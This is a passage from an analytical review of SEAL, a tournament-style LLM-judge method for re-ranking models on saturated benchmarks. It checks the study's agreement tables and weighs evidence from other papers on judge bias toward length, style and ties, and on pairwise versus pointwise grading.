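To find the winner of a match, the program counts a vote for the left answer as −1, a vote for the right as +1 and a tie as 0, multiplies each vote by the judge's confidence, and adds the results. Suppose two solutions to a GSM8K problem tie on correctness and completeness. The judge votes for the left one on reasoning, with a confidence of 0.8, and for the right one on clarity, with a confidence of 0.3. The total is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so the left solution advances.

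It isn't clear how much the checklist contributes to this total. In the main description of the method, votes on both principles and checklist items count, but in the judge's prompt, only votes on principles do. If the prompt is right, a new checklist item can change the winner only by drawing the judge's attention to something that changes its vote on a principle.

HumanEval's problem 92, about checking three whole-number inputs, shows how the growing checklist can help. The meta-judge replaced a vague item in the first checklist with specific checks, including whether the program tests each input's type with Python's isinstance and whether it avoids silently converting a decimal to a whole number. The judge then gave decisive verdicts. Chen and colleagues chose this persuasive example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a new item helps.

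SEAL uses 57.5% fewer calls than full pairwise judging and costs 66% less on HumanEval. It could well be slower, though, if a tester has enough computing capacity to run all 28 pairwise comparisons at once. Those comparisons don't depend on each other, whereas SEAL has to finish each round before it can write new criteria and start the next. Chen and colleagues present SEAL as faster because they measure delay by the number of calls made one after another.

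### Agreement with full pairwise judging

Chen and colleagues use the full pairwise ranking as their reference. For each method, the table gives Spearman's rho between its ranking and the reference, and the number of benchmarks on which the two rankings have the same top model.

| Method | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU | BFCL | Same model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native metric | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0 of 4 |
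| Pointwise | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 3 of 4 |
| Fixed rubric | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 2 of 4 |
| Listwise | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2 of 4 |
| Plain bracket | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 3 of 4 |
| SEAL | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4 of 4 |

Two of the GSM8K figures seem to be swapped. The ranks on the study's leaderboard give 0.83 for listwise judging and 0.81 for SEAL. The difference is small, but it contradicts the study's statement that SEAL agrees best, or equal best, on every benchmark. With the corrected figures, plain pointwise grading ties with SEAL on both GSM8K and HumanEval.

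That makes SEAL's advantage over pointwise grading smaller than its advantage over full pairwise judging. On HumanEval, pointwise grading reaches the same correlation for $17.10 instead of $58.67. SEAL does better on MMLU and BFCL, and on GSM8K it picks the same winner as full pairwise judging, while pointwise grading does not. That winner, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 0.549 under full pairwise judging, and the next two models score 0.542. If these scores are win rates, as their average of almost exactly 0.5 suggests, Claude Sonnet 4 leads by about seven of its 1,050 comparisons.

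Of the 24 correlations in the table, 16 pass the chance threshold of 0.738 for eight models. The eight that fail are:

- the native metric on HumanEval, GSM8K and BFCL;
- the fixed rubric on HumanEval and GSM8K;
- listwise judging on HumanEval and MMLU;
- the plain bracket on GSM8K.

The rank correlation of −0.57 between the native and full pairwise rankings on GSM8K is weak evidence that the judge reversed a meaningful order. Two unrelated rankings of eight models would have a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven. The highest and lowest native scores also differ by fewer than three problems out of 150, so the native order was probably close to arbitrary.

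The correlation is higher for SEAL than for the plain bracket on all four benchmarks, rising from 0.93 to 0.95 on HumanEval, from 0.57 to 0.81 on GSM8K, from 0.93 to 1.00 on MMLU and from 0.83 to 0.98 on BFCL. This is encouraging for SEAL's growing checklist, but its extra calls also include a separate critique in the semi-finals and final, which may account for some of the improvement.

The HumanEval improvement is also no larger than the variation between unchanged runs. Chen and colleagues ran SEAL four times on HumanEval with its final settings. Across the six pairs of runs, rho averaged 0.972 and the lowest value was 0.952. The same model came first in every run.

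They also drew random samples of about half the tasks, 30 times per benchmark, and compared SEAL's ranking on each sample with its ranking on the full set:

| Benchmark | Average rho | Lowest rho |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The leading model was the same in every sample. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each half-sample is part of the full set it is compared with. Comparing two halves with no tasks in common would be a harder test. The study gives no such result for BFCL.

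### How far each method spreads the scores

The study reports these resolution gains, which compare the spread of each method's scores with that of the native scores:

| Method | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1.18 | 5.29 | 1.13 | 0.70 |
| Fixed rubric | 0.12 | 5.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Listwise | 9.84 | 28.64 | 3.52 | 1.83 |
| Plain bracket | 1.77 | 9.87 | 1.30 | 0.54 |
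| SEAL | 2.10 | 10.50 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Full pairwise | 1.88 | 30.07 | 1.77 | 0.64 |

The gains are largest on GSM8K, where the native scores are closest together. On BFCL, where the native scores are far apart, every method except listwise judging has a gain below 1, which means it brought the scores closer together. Full pairwise judging, the study's reference method, has one of the smallest gains on BFCL.

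The GSM8K figures are again unreliable. The summary gains don't match the leaderboard scores, which give a gain of about 10 for full pairwise judging and about 9.1 for SEAL. The correlations for SEAL and listwise judging don't match the leaderboard either, so some of the summary figures may come from a different run.

### GSM8K: one model both first and last

These are the places of the eight models on GSM8K under all seven methods, in the order of their native scores:

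| Candidate | Native | Pointwise | Fixed rubric | Listwise | Plain bracket | Full pairwise | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| o4-mini-high | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
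| Qwen3 30B | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Five models come first under at least one method. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest native score, yet it ranks first under both pointwise grading and listwise judging. It ranks fifth under the fixed rubric, but its score of 0.991 is only 0.004 below the leader's.

GPT-5 falls from first to seventh, but its low position doesn't depend on whether the judge sees other answers. All four methods that compare answers rank it seventh, and plain pointwise grading ranks it sixth. Among the judging methods, only the fixed rubric, whose scores are nearly tied, ranks it higher. GPT-5's solutions may have been correct but shown less working than its rivals' solutions, though this is only a guess because the published results don't include them.

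Qwen3 235B is third by native score and last under every judging method, usually by a wide margin. The drop is suspiciously large. Its native score of 97.3% means about four of 150 answers were wrong, but under the fixed rubric it scored 0.834 while the others scored around 0.99. That gap is equivalent to about 24 more answers scored zero. The judge may have taken off a little for poor reasoning in many solutions. It is also possible that some of the stored answers were incomplete and that the native score came from a different set of answers.

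The rank of o4-mini-high differs most between the two fixed-checklist methods. It comes first in the plain bracket and sixth in full pairwise judging. Both methods use the same judge, prompt and checklist, so the difference must come from the schedule and aggregation, or from chance. The top four models in the plain bracket score 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.499, so a few different verdicts could have put any of them first.

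The initial tiers may also have influenced the bracket. Like the listwise ranking, they come from seeing all the answers at once, and on GSM8K the plain bracket's ranking has a rho of 0.88 with the listwise ranking but only 0.57 with full pairwise judging. On HumanEval, the plain bracket is closer to full pairwise judging (0.93) than to the listwise ranking (0.76), so the effect of the tiers can't be large everywhere.

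### HumanEval: an order inside half a percentage point

On HumanEval, six problems out of 162 separate the highest and lowest native scores. The judging methods agree completely about first place and disagree about much of the rest:

| Candidate | Native | Pointwise | Fixed rubric | Listwise | Plain bracket | Full pairwise | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
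| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| o4-mini-high | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5 rises from fifth to first under every protocol when GPT-5.5 is the judge, which is the clearest result in the pool. Because both models come from the same developer, a preference for a familiar style of code could explain the rise as well as better programs could.

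Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed every test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still ranks sixth under three of the judging methods. Under the fixed rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro falls to last, six places below its native position, and Qwen3 Coder Plus rises from last to third.

The fixed rubric scores behind these moves all lie between about 0.305 and 0.310. Giving a single program full marks instead of zero would raise a model's average by 1/162, or about 0.006, which is more than the gap between first and last place. The rubric therefore barely separated the models, and an almost arbitrary order would produce a rho as low as the 0.10 observed.

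The fixed rubric's scores on HumanEval are also oddly low. It gave every model about 0.31, while plain pointwise grading gave the same programs between 0.93 and 0.97. On the other three benchmarks, the fixed rubric usually produced higher scores than plain pointwise grading. Chen and colleagues don't explain the low scores. GPT-5.5 wrote the rubric in one extra call before grading began, so a poor rubric or a fault in converting its scores would have affected all 1,296 grades. The result is therefore weak evidence about flat rubrics in general.

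### MMLU and BFCL: weaker models steady the order

The rankings on MMLU move less:

| Candidate | Native | Pointwise | Fixed rubric | Listwise | Plain bracket | Full pairwise | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
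| GPT-5.4 nano | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Every method ranks GPT-5 mini first or second and Claude 3.5 Haiku seventh or eighth. Listwise judging differs most from the other methods. It moves GPT-5.4 nano up to second and Qwen3.6 Plus down to sixth, so its correlation falls just short of the chance threshold.

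The bottom two models are MiniMax M2.7, with a native accuracy of 93.0% on this multiple-choice test, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 71.0%. That 22-point gap is much too large to call a native tie. Pointwise grading, the fixed rubric and listwise judging all rank MiniMax higher, but the plain bracket, full pairwise judging and SEAL rank Haiku higher. The MMLU principles include helpfulness and style as well as accuracy, so Haiku could have won comparisons in which both models were right or both were wrong. MiniMax's stored answers may also have been worse than its native score suggests.

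On BFCL, the groups hardly mix:

| Candidate | Native | Pointwise | Fixed rubric | Listwise | Plain bracket | Full pairwise | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 Turbo | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
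| o4-mini-high | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

All seven methods rank the same five models at the top, with Kimi K2.6 always fifth, and the same three at the bottom. The native scores also drop between the fifth and sixth models, from 81.7% to 71.6%. The methods differ only in the order within each group.

This division raises the correlations. Across all eight models, the native and full pairwise rankings have a rho of 0.71. For the top five, it is 0.20, because full pairwise judging moves Qwen3 Coder and Gemini 2.5 Flash ahead of GLM-5 Turbo and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The higher figure is therefore little help in deciding which of the top five is best.

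The difference between the benchmarks is also visible in how far individual models move. For each model, the range is its lowest place minus its highest across the seven methods:

| Benchmark | Native gap from first to last | Average range of places | Largest range | Average rho with full pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.8 points | 4.8 | 7 | 0.45 |
| HumanEval | 3.7 points | 4.4 | 6 | 0.67 |
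| BFCL | 21.4 points | 1.9 | 3 | 0.88 |
| MMLU | 23.5 points | 2.4 | 4 | 0.87 |

The rankings vary most where the native scores nearly tie. The simplest explanation is that a protocol can easily reorder models of almost equal quality, but only a much stronger bias would lift a poor model above a good one. Four benchmarks are too few to establish this, and they also differ in their model pools and in the kind of answer being judged. A judge can examine a program or a chain of arithmetic in more detail than a function call, so there is more room for disagreement on HumanEval and GSM8K.

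Chen and colleagues say they chose models whose leaderboard scores were already close. This is true of the GSM8K and HumanEval pools but not of BFCL and MMLU. The high agreement on those two therefore shows partly that the methods can identify clearly weaker models, which the native metric could already do at almost no cost.

### Where the design leaves room for doubt

The native ranking may not be based on the answers that the judge read. The native scores fit the number of tasks on HumanEval, but some scores on the other three benchmarks don't. Four of the eight GSM8K scores are impossible with 150 problems. Gemini 3 Flash's 97.8%, for example, would require 146.7 correct answers. On BFCL, with 100 tasks, seven of the eight scores aren't whole percentages, and several MMLU scores don't fit 110 questions.

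The native scores may come from the public leaderboards that Chen and colleagues used to select the models, or they may be averages over several runs. If they come from the leaderboards, a model's rank could change between the native ranking and a judged ranking because the questions or answers differed, as well as the grading. DeepSeek-R1's rise from last on GSM8K and MiniMax's fall on MMLU would then be weaker evidence that the grading method changes rankings. Comparisons among the six judging methods don't have this problem.

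Position bias could affect the reference ranking itself, because the judge saw each pair of answers in only one order. Chen and colleagues don't say how they decided which answer went on the left. If they chose at random for each task, the bias would mostly average out over the benchmark. If they always used the same order of models, the bias could have consistently favored some models, and the order at the top of the GSM8K ranking would be especially easy to change because the gaps there are small.

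The pairwise prompt also has a slot for a model label beside each answer. The judge may never have seen the real names, since an example in the prompt that sorts answers into tiers uses neutral labels such as "model_A", but the study doesn't confirm this. Even without names, GPT-5.5 might recognise and favour the style of other OpenAI models.

The leaderboards show no general favouritism of this kind. OpenAI models appear eight times across the four pools. When full pairwise judging replaces the native ranking, they gain eight places in total on HumanEval and MMLU and lose nine on GSM8K and BFCL. The judge could still be biased on particular kinds of task, and GPT-5's rise to first on HumanEval remains hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 was the only judge, and a second one from another developer would have been a useful check.

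Some of the candidates were already old when the study came out. GPT-5 mini, which wins on MMLU under most methods, dates from August 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears in three of the four pools, was released on 19 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. It ranked third of 161 models on the group's capability index at release and now ranks 38th of 240, with a score of 156 against 173 for the best model. The strongest models from late 2026 would probably have even closer native scores on GSM8K and HumanEval, and might not have the clear gap that kept the BFCL rankings stable.

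## Whether full pairwise judging is the right standard

SEAL's rho of 1.00 on MMLU means that its ranking matches the one from full pairwise judging. The ranking is therefore accurate only if the full pairwise ranking is right. The argument for regrading saturated benchmarks in this way has four premises:

1. Models that tie on the native metric can still differ in quality.
2. The difference concerns the skill that the benchmark tests.
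3. An LLM judge can detect the difference.
4. Comparing every pair of answers detects it best, so a ranking close to the full pairwise one is accurate.

The argument holds even if the judge is imperfect. A judge that prefers the better model's answer only 55% of the time will still rank two models correctly about 89% of the time after 150 tasks, because most of its errors cancel out. Chen and colleagues also want to keep the native metric and add information where its scores tie.

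But a consistent bias towards one model's style doesn't cancel out, and more tasks just make the wrong order look more certain.

### Errors in the key and gaps in the tests

The native metric can miss a real difference when the answer key has errors. If GSM8K's error rate is close to the 2% ceiling Cobbe and colleagues estimated, three of the 150 problems in the SEAL experiment could be faulty, which would be enough to account for the whole gap between the first and last models on the native metric.

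Suppose model A matches the answer key on 144 problems and model B on 146, but the key is wrong on three. If A solved those three correctly and B gave the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorised them, the corrected scores are 147 for A and 143 for B. B's lead of two problems becomes a lead of four for A.

Full pairwise judging could reveal a case where the key is wrong, since the judge doesn't see the key. But it could also introduce mistakes on problems where the key is right. Correcting three entries in the key takes less work, and the correction applies to every model tested afterwards.

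The same is true of gaps in HumanEval's tests. In the problem about three whole-number inputs, SEAL's meta-judge wrote checks for programs that accept 3.0 or silently convert it to 3. A programmer could turn these checks into unit tests, which take almost no compute and give the same result every time. The judge helps find the gap here, but it doesn't have to grade every program afterwards.

GSM8K also misses flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, and unit tests can't replace a judge for detecting it. This is probably the best case for regrading, because responses with the same final number can differ in the skill the benchmark is supposed to test.

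The first premise therefore holds for some tasks, but not necessarily for most tasks in a benchmark. Two models may also tie because the benchmark has too few hard problems to separate them. Regrading answers to easy problems doesn't show which model would do better on hard ones.

### Whether the criteria fit the benchmark

The judge's criteria fit some benchmarks much better than others, and they fit BFCL best. The judge considers whether the model called the right function, gave accurate inputs, followed the required format and declined when no function applied. BFCL already tests nearly all of this, so only the criterion about the form of the response adds much.

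At the other extreme is MMLU, where the judge's checklist includes whether the answer is actionable for the user's situation and whether its length and structure fit the question. If the question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, the correct choice is B and the user has nothing to act on. If two answers both choose B, the judge can prefer one only because of the text around the letter.

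The instructions also conflict. The judge must not reward "cosmetic differences", but style is one of the five MMLU principles. A judge could reasonably ignore a neater layout under the general instruction or reward it under the style principle.

For HumanEval and GSM8K, some of the judging criteria fit what the benchmark measures and others fit less well. Handling edge cases is part of writing a correct function, but HumanEval's definition of correctness doesn't include readability. GSM8K tests mathematical reasoning, so sound reasoning matters there. Clarity, which here means that the final answer is easy to identify, is closer to presentation.

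Other researchers have chosen different criteria for the same kinds of task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tried a coding prompt that tells the judge to prefer correct code and then, if both programs work, concise and readable code. Under this prompt, a short program might beat a longer one that checks more unusual inputs, but lose to it under SEAL's criteria. If both programs pass HumanEval's tests, the benchmark doesn't rank one above the other.

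### A terse answer and a well-argued mistake

Suppose one model answers the clips problem with just "72" and another explains each step before giving 72. Both get the same score on the native metric. A judge that follows the GSM8K criteria would probably prefer the explained answer, since the judge can check its steps.

The preference for worked steps is partly justified, because the steps are some evidence that the model didn't guess and a student would find them more useful. But if the prompt asked only for the number, the terse model did what the user wanted. If it answers tersely on all 150 problems, it may lose all 150 comparisons because of that one habit, so the verdicts shouldn't be counted as independent evidence about its reasoning.

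Now suppose the explained answer is wrong. It says that Natalia sold 24 clips in May, then adds 48 and 24 and gets 74. Under SEAL's voting rule, with the terse answer on the left, the judge could vote like this:

| Criterion | Better answer | Confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | terse | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Sound reasoning | tie | – | 0 |
| Completeness | explained | 0.6 | +0.6 |
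| Clarity | explained | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Total | | | +0.3 |

The wrong answer wins. A good judge would probably mark it down for reasoning too, so this may be rare, but the voting rule doesn't prevent it. SEAL assigns a weight to each principle, but the rule in the judge's prompt uses only the votes and the confidence. So even when the judge is certain about correctness, its milder preferences on other principles can decide the result.

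Real judges make this kind of mistake. Zhou and colleagues examined more than 100 cases in which a judge's written feedback was meant to help a model improve its answer. Some judges gave high scores to answers with real errors because the answers were easy to follow, and criticised minor style issues in fully correct answers. Some of the revisions that followed made correct answers wrong.

A tester can avoid the problem on GSM8K by checking answers against the answer key first and having the judge compare only the correct ones. If the correct answer is 72, a well-argued response that concludes 74 then can't beat a terse one that concludes 72, although the judge may still prefer a longer correct response to the terse one.

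### Choosing the best of ten answers

JETTS, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests whether judges can find correct answers without an answer key. For each problem, a model writes ten answers, one by greedy decoding (always picking the most likely next token) and nine with some randomness. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and the answer with the most points becomes the final answer. JETTS then uses the native metric to check whether that answer is right.

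The judge's contribution is measured by

h = (judge − greedy) / (best available − greedy),

where each term is the share of problems solved. The best available result is what a perfect judge would get by choosing a correct answer whenever there is one. A value of 1 means the judge was perfect, and a negative value means it would have been better to keep the greedy answer.

These are results for two of the models. HumanEval+ is a refined version of HumanEval.

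| How the final answer was chosen | GSM8K, answers by Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval+, answers by Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| Greedy answer | 85.7% | 75.6% |
| Majority vote on the final number | 90.8% | – |
| Worst judge | 85.2% | 67.1% |
| Best judge | 93.7% | 79.3% |
| Best available | 96.4% | 90.9% |

On GSM8K, the best judge achieved about 75% of the possible improvement. A majority vote, which needs no judge, achieved 48%. Only two judges, both with 70 billion parameters, beat the majority vote by a useful margin, and only when fairly weak models wrote the answers. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers, the vote reached 96.8%.

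The judges did worse on code. The answers chosen by the best judge solved six more HumanEval+ problems than the greedy answers did, out of a possible 25 more, and those chosen by the worst solved 14 fewer. The judge that did best on GSM8K only matched the greedy result on code. Larger judges helped with mathematics but not reliably with code.

One reason may be that these judges read a program without running it. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), the judge receives the programming task, one or two responses and an instruction. It has to work out from the text alone whether a program fails on an empty list, for example, which a unit test could check immediately.

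JETTS also gives some support to the fourth premise. Pairwise judging usually chose better answers than separate scores from 1 to 5. The exception was MBPP+, another set of short Python problems, where all the protocols did worse than the greedy answer. Judges were too generous when they scored answers separately, and some gave all ten answers the same high score, so the result depended on how the tester broke the ties.

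JETTS is harder than an ordinary leaderboard in one respect. All ten answers come from the same model, so the judge can't rely much on differences in style. The eight answers in the SEAL experiment come from different models, and the judge could favour one for its layout or tone, which would make its verdicts more consistent but not more accurate.

### Newer judges are better at correctness

The JETTS judges have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and are now old. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including several frontier models from spring 2026. One of their test sets was JudgeBench, with 350 items labelled for objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 96.4% of the labels and Claude Opus 4.6 with 95.6%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. Several of the newer models had their built-in reasoning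 turned off, so they might score even higher with it on.

These results make the third premise much more plausible for correctness. But a judge that detects correctness well may not agree with people's preferences. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers in areas including mathematics and code.

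OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with 81.2% of JudgeBench's labels. The study didn't include GPT-5.5, the judge in the SEAL experiment. On GSM8K, though, GPT-5.5 should rarely have trouble with the final answer. Finding differences between two correct solutions is harder.

### Grading the steps, not just the answer

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on this kind of grading in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected 224 high school students' solutions to 14 exam problems on topics such as derivatives and conic sections, and had language models write another 224 solutions to the same problems. Experts graded both sets step by step. The judges received the correct solution and a rubric for each problem and scored one answer at a time.

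The table gives the share of solutions on which the judge's score differed from the expert's by at least two points. A gap that large usually means the judge missed an important step or gave credit for one that wasn't there.

| Judge | Student solutions | Model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

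A second human grader regraded 50 of the student solutions and never differed from the first by two points or more. The rubrics were therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently.

The right-hand column matters more for leaderboards, where judges grade answers written by models. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge of these answers, made a large error on about one in eight. The rate would probably be lower on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier.

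Mao and colleagues examined 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least two points. In 26, it misjudged the severity of an error, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. In the other 18, it graded wrongly because of unusual formatting or skipped steps.

Leniency changes a ranking when it raises some models' scores more than others, and a judge that overlooks logical gaps gives too much credit to the models that leave them. This weakens the third premise for GSM8K in the most important case, because flawed reasoning behind a correct answer is the best reason to regrade the benchmark. A judge that can't follow solutions with skipped steps may also mark down terse solutions that are sound.

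### Evidence for comparing answers

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people can compare two things more reliably than they can give each one an absolute value. To test whether this holds for grading, a researcher needs to know which answer is better without relying on comparisons or scores.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this by building differences in quality into the responses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate), using prompts that varied traits such as depth, precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer either scored three responses with a rubric or compared all three pairs. Fifty-one lawyers took part, and GPT-5.4 did the same grading.

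| Grader | Rho, comparisons | Rho, rubrics | Pairs in the right order, comparisons | Pairs in the right order, rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.421 | −0.250 | 59.9% | 42.7% |

Rho here is the correlation with the intended order, averaged over the 30 tasks. The difference between 0.908 and 0.150 is so large because each task's rho combines the judgments of many lawyers on just three quality levels, which turns a modest advantage on each pair into a nearly perfect order. The share of individual pairs in the right order differs by only about 13 percentage points. Comparisons also took the lawyers less than half as long as rubric scores, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7.

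Yang and colleagues tested eight language models as judges, and all of them put more pairs in the right order with comparisons than with rubric scores. GPT-5.4's rubric scores did worse than chance partly because these rubrics deduct points for faults, and the deductions cancelled out the extra points that better responses earned. Removing the deductions made the rubric scores much more accurate.

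The rubrics also varied by task, so these results don't directly measure the flat rubrics that Chen and colleagues used. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, which suggests that the criteria often missed the differences built into the responses.

### How much of the advantage was length

Picking the longer response in each *JudgmentBench* pair would recover the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. Recovering that order is therefore not proof of good legal judgment.

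To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker response in 300 pairs so that it was longer than the excellent one. The same lawyers who had preferred the excellent response 70.3% of the time in the original pairs preferred it 43.7% of the time in the new ones.

A simple model splits the original preference into a length part L and a remainder Q:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437.

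Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over a coin flip was therefore associated with length. Without the length effect, they would have chosen the excellent response about 57% of the time.

This doesn't prove the lawyers were biased, since a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker responses may have improved them in other ways. But the researchers didn't repeat the rubric grading with the lengths reversed, so it's unclear how much of comparisons' advantage over rubrics would remain.

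GPT-5.4 seems to have relied less on surface features, such as word count and headings, than the lawyers did. A statistical model that used just these features predicted GPT-5.4's preferences only slightly better than chance. The same approach predicted the lawyers' preferences better, and those of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini best.

### Evidence against comparing answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied the opposite risk, that a judge finds a difference that shouldn't matter. They rewrote answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing how well they met the grading criterion. Four open-weight judges, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion, then graded them.

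In one experiment, LLM judges compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, then compared them again after the researchers rewrote the losing answer. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied by the scores flipped in about 9% of cases. The larger judges did no better overall than the small ones.

MT-Bench has no answer key for most questions, so some rewritten answers may really have been better. A second experiment reduced this problem by having the judge assess only whether each answer followed three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs. A script confirmed that both answers did, so the right verdict was a tie.

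| Judge | Ties, separate scores | Ties, pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The pairwise prompt allowed ties, but the judges almost never used them. Separate scoring was usually right here, though partly because it is less sensitive. A low flip rate is a good sign only if the judge can also recognise better answers. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would tie every pair and never change its preference, but it would be useless for ranking.

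### Why the two findings don't conflict

*JudgmentBench* tested whether a grader would notice which response in each pair was meant to be better. The formatting experiment tested whether a judge would leave two equally good answers tied. Comparing answers makes a judge more sensitive to all kinds of differences, so it can do better on the first test and worse on the second.

A saturated benchmark contains many more pairs of equally good solutions. Suppose model A gives a better solution than model B on ten of 150 GSM8K problems and an equally good one on the other 140. The judge picks the better solution nine times out of ten, but it is also slightly biased toward B's confident tone.

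| Verdicts | Wins for A | Wins for B | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten problems where A is better | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| The other 140, if the judge never declares a tie | 56 | 84 | 0 |
| The other 140, if it usually declares a tie | 6 | 9 | 125 |

If the judge never declares a tie, B wins by 85 to 65, even though the judge is right on nine of the ten problems where one solution is better. If the judge usually declares a tie when the solutions are equally good, A wins by 15 to 10. The judge's preference for B's tone is equally strong in both cases, with B winning 60% of the equally good pairs that aren't declared ties. A has the better solutions, but whether A ranks first depends on how often the judge declares a tie.

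The judge in the SEAL experiment, GPT-5.5, is told to vote for a tie when it finds no concrete differences beyond cosmetic ones. It may follow this instruction much better than the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues don't report how often it followed the instruction, which makes their pairwise ranking hard to assess.

Figures from Norman and colleagues suggest that newer judges may still have trouble with ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.511. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

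κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Norman and colleagues say the gap between 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511 arises because raw agreement includes lucky guesses, and they put chance agreement at about one-third. But correcting 84.9% for that much chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the reported kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.511 would mean agreement on about 67% of all pairs, so the judge must have done much worse on the ties.

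### A judge can be consistently wrong

Chen and colleagues found that SEAL's ranking hardly changed when they ran it again on HumanEval. This is evidence of reliability, meaning that the measurement repeats, but it is little evidence of validity, because a biased judge can repeat its mistakes.

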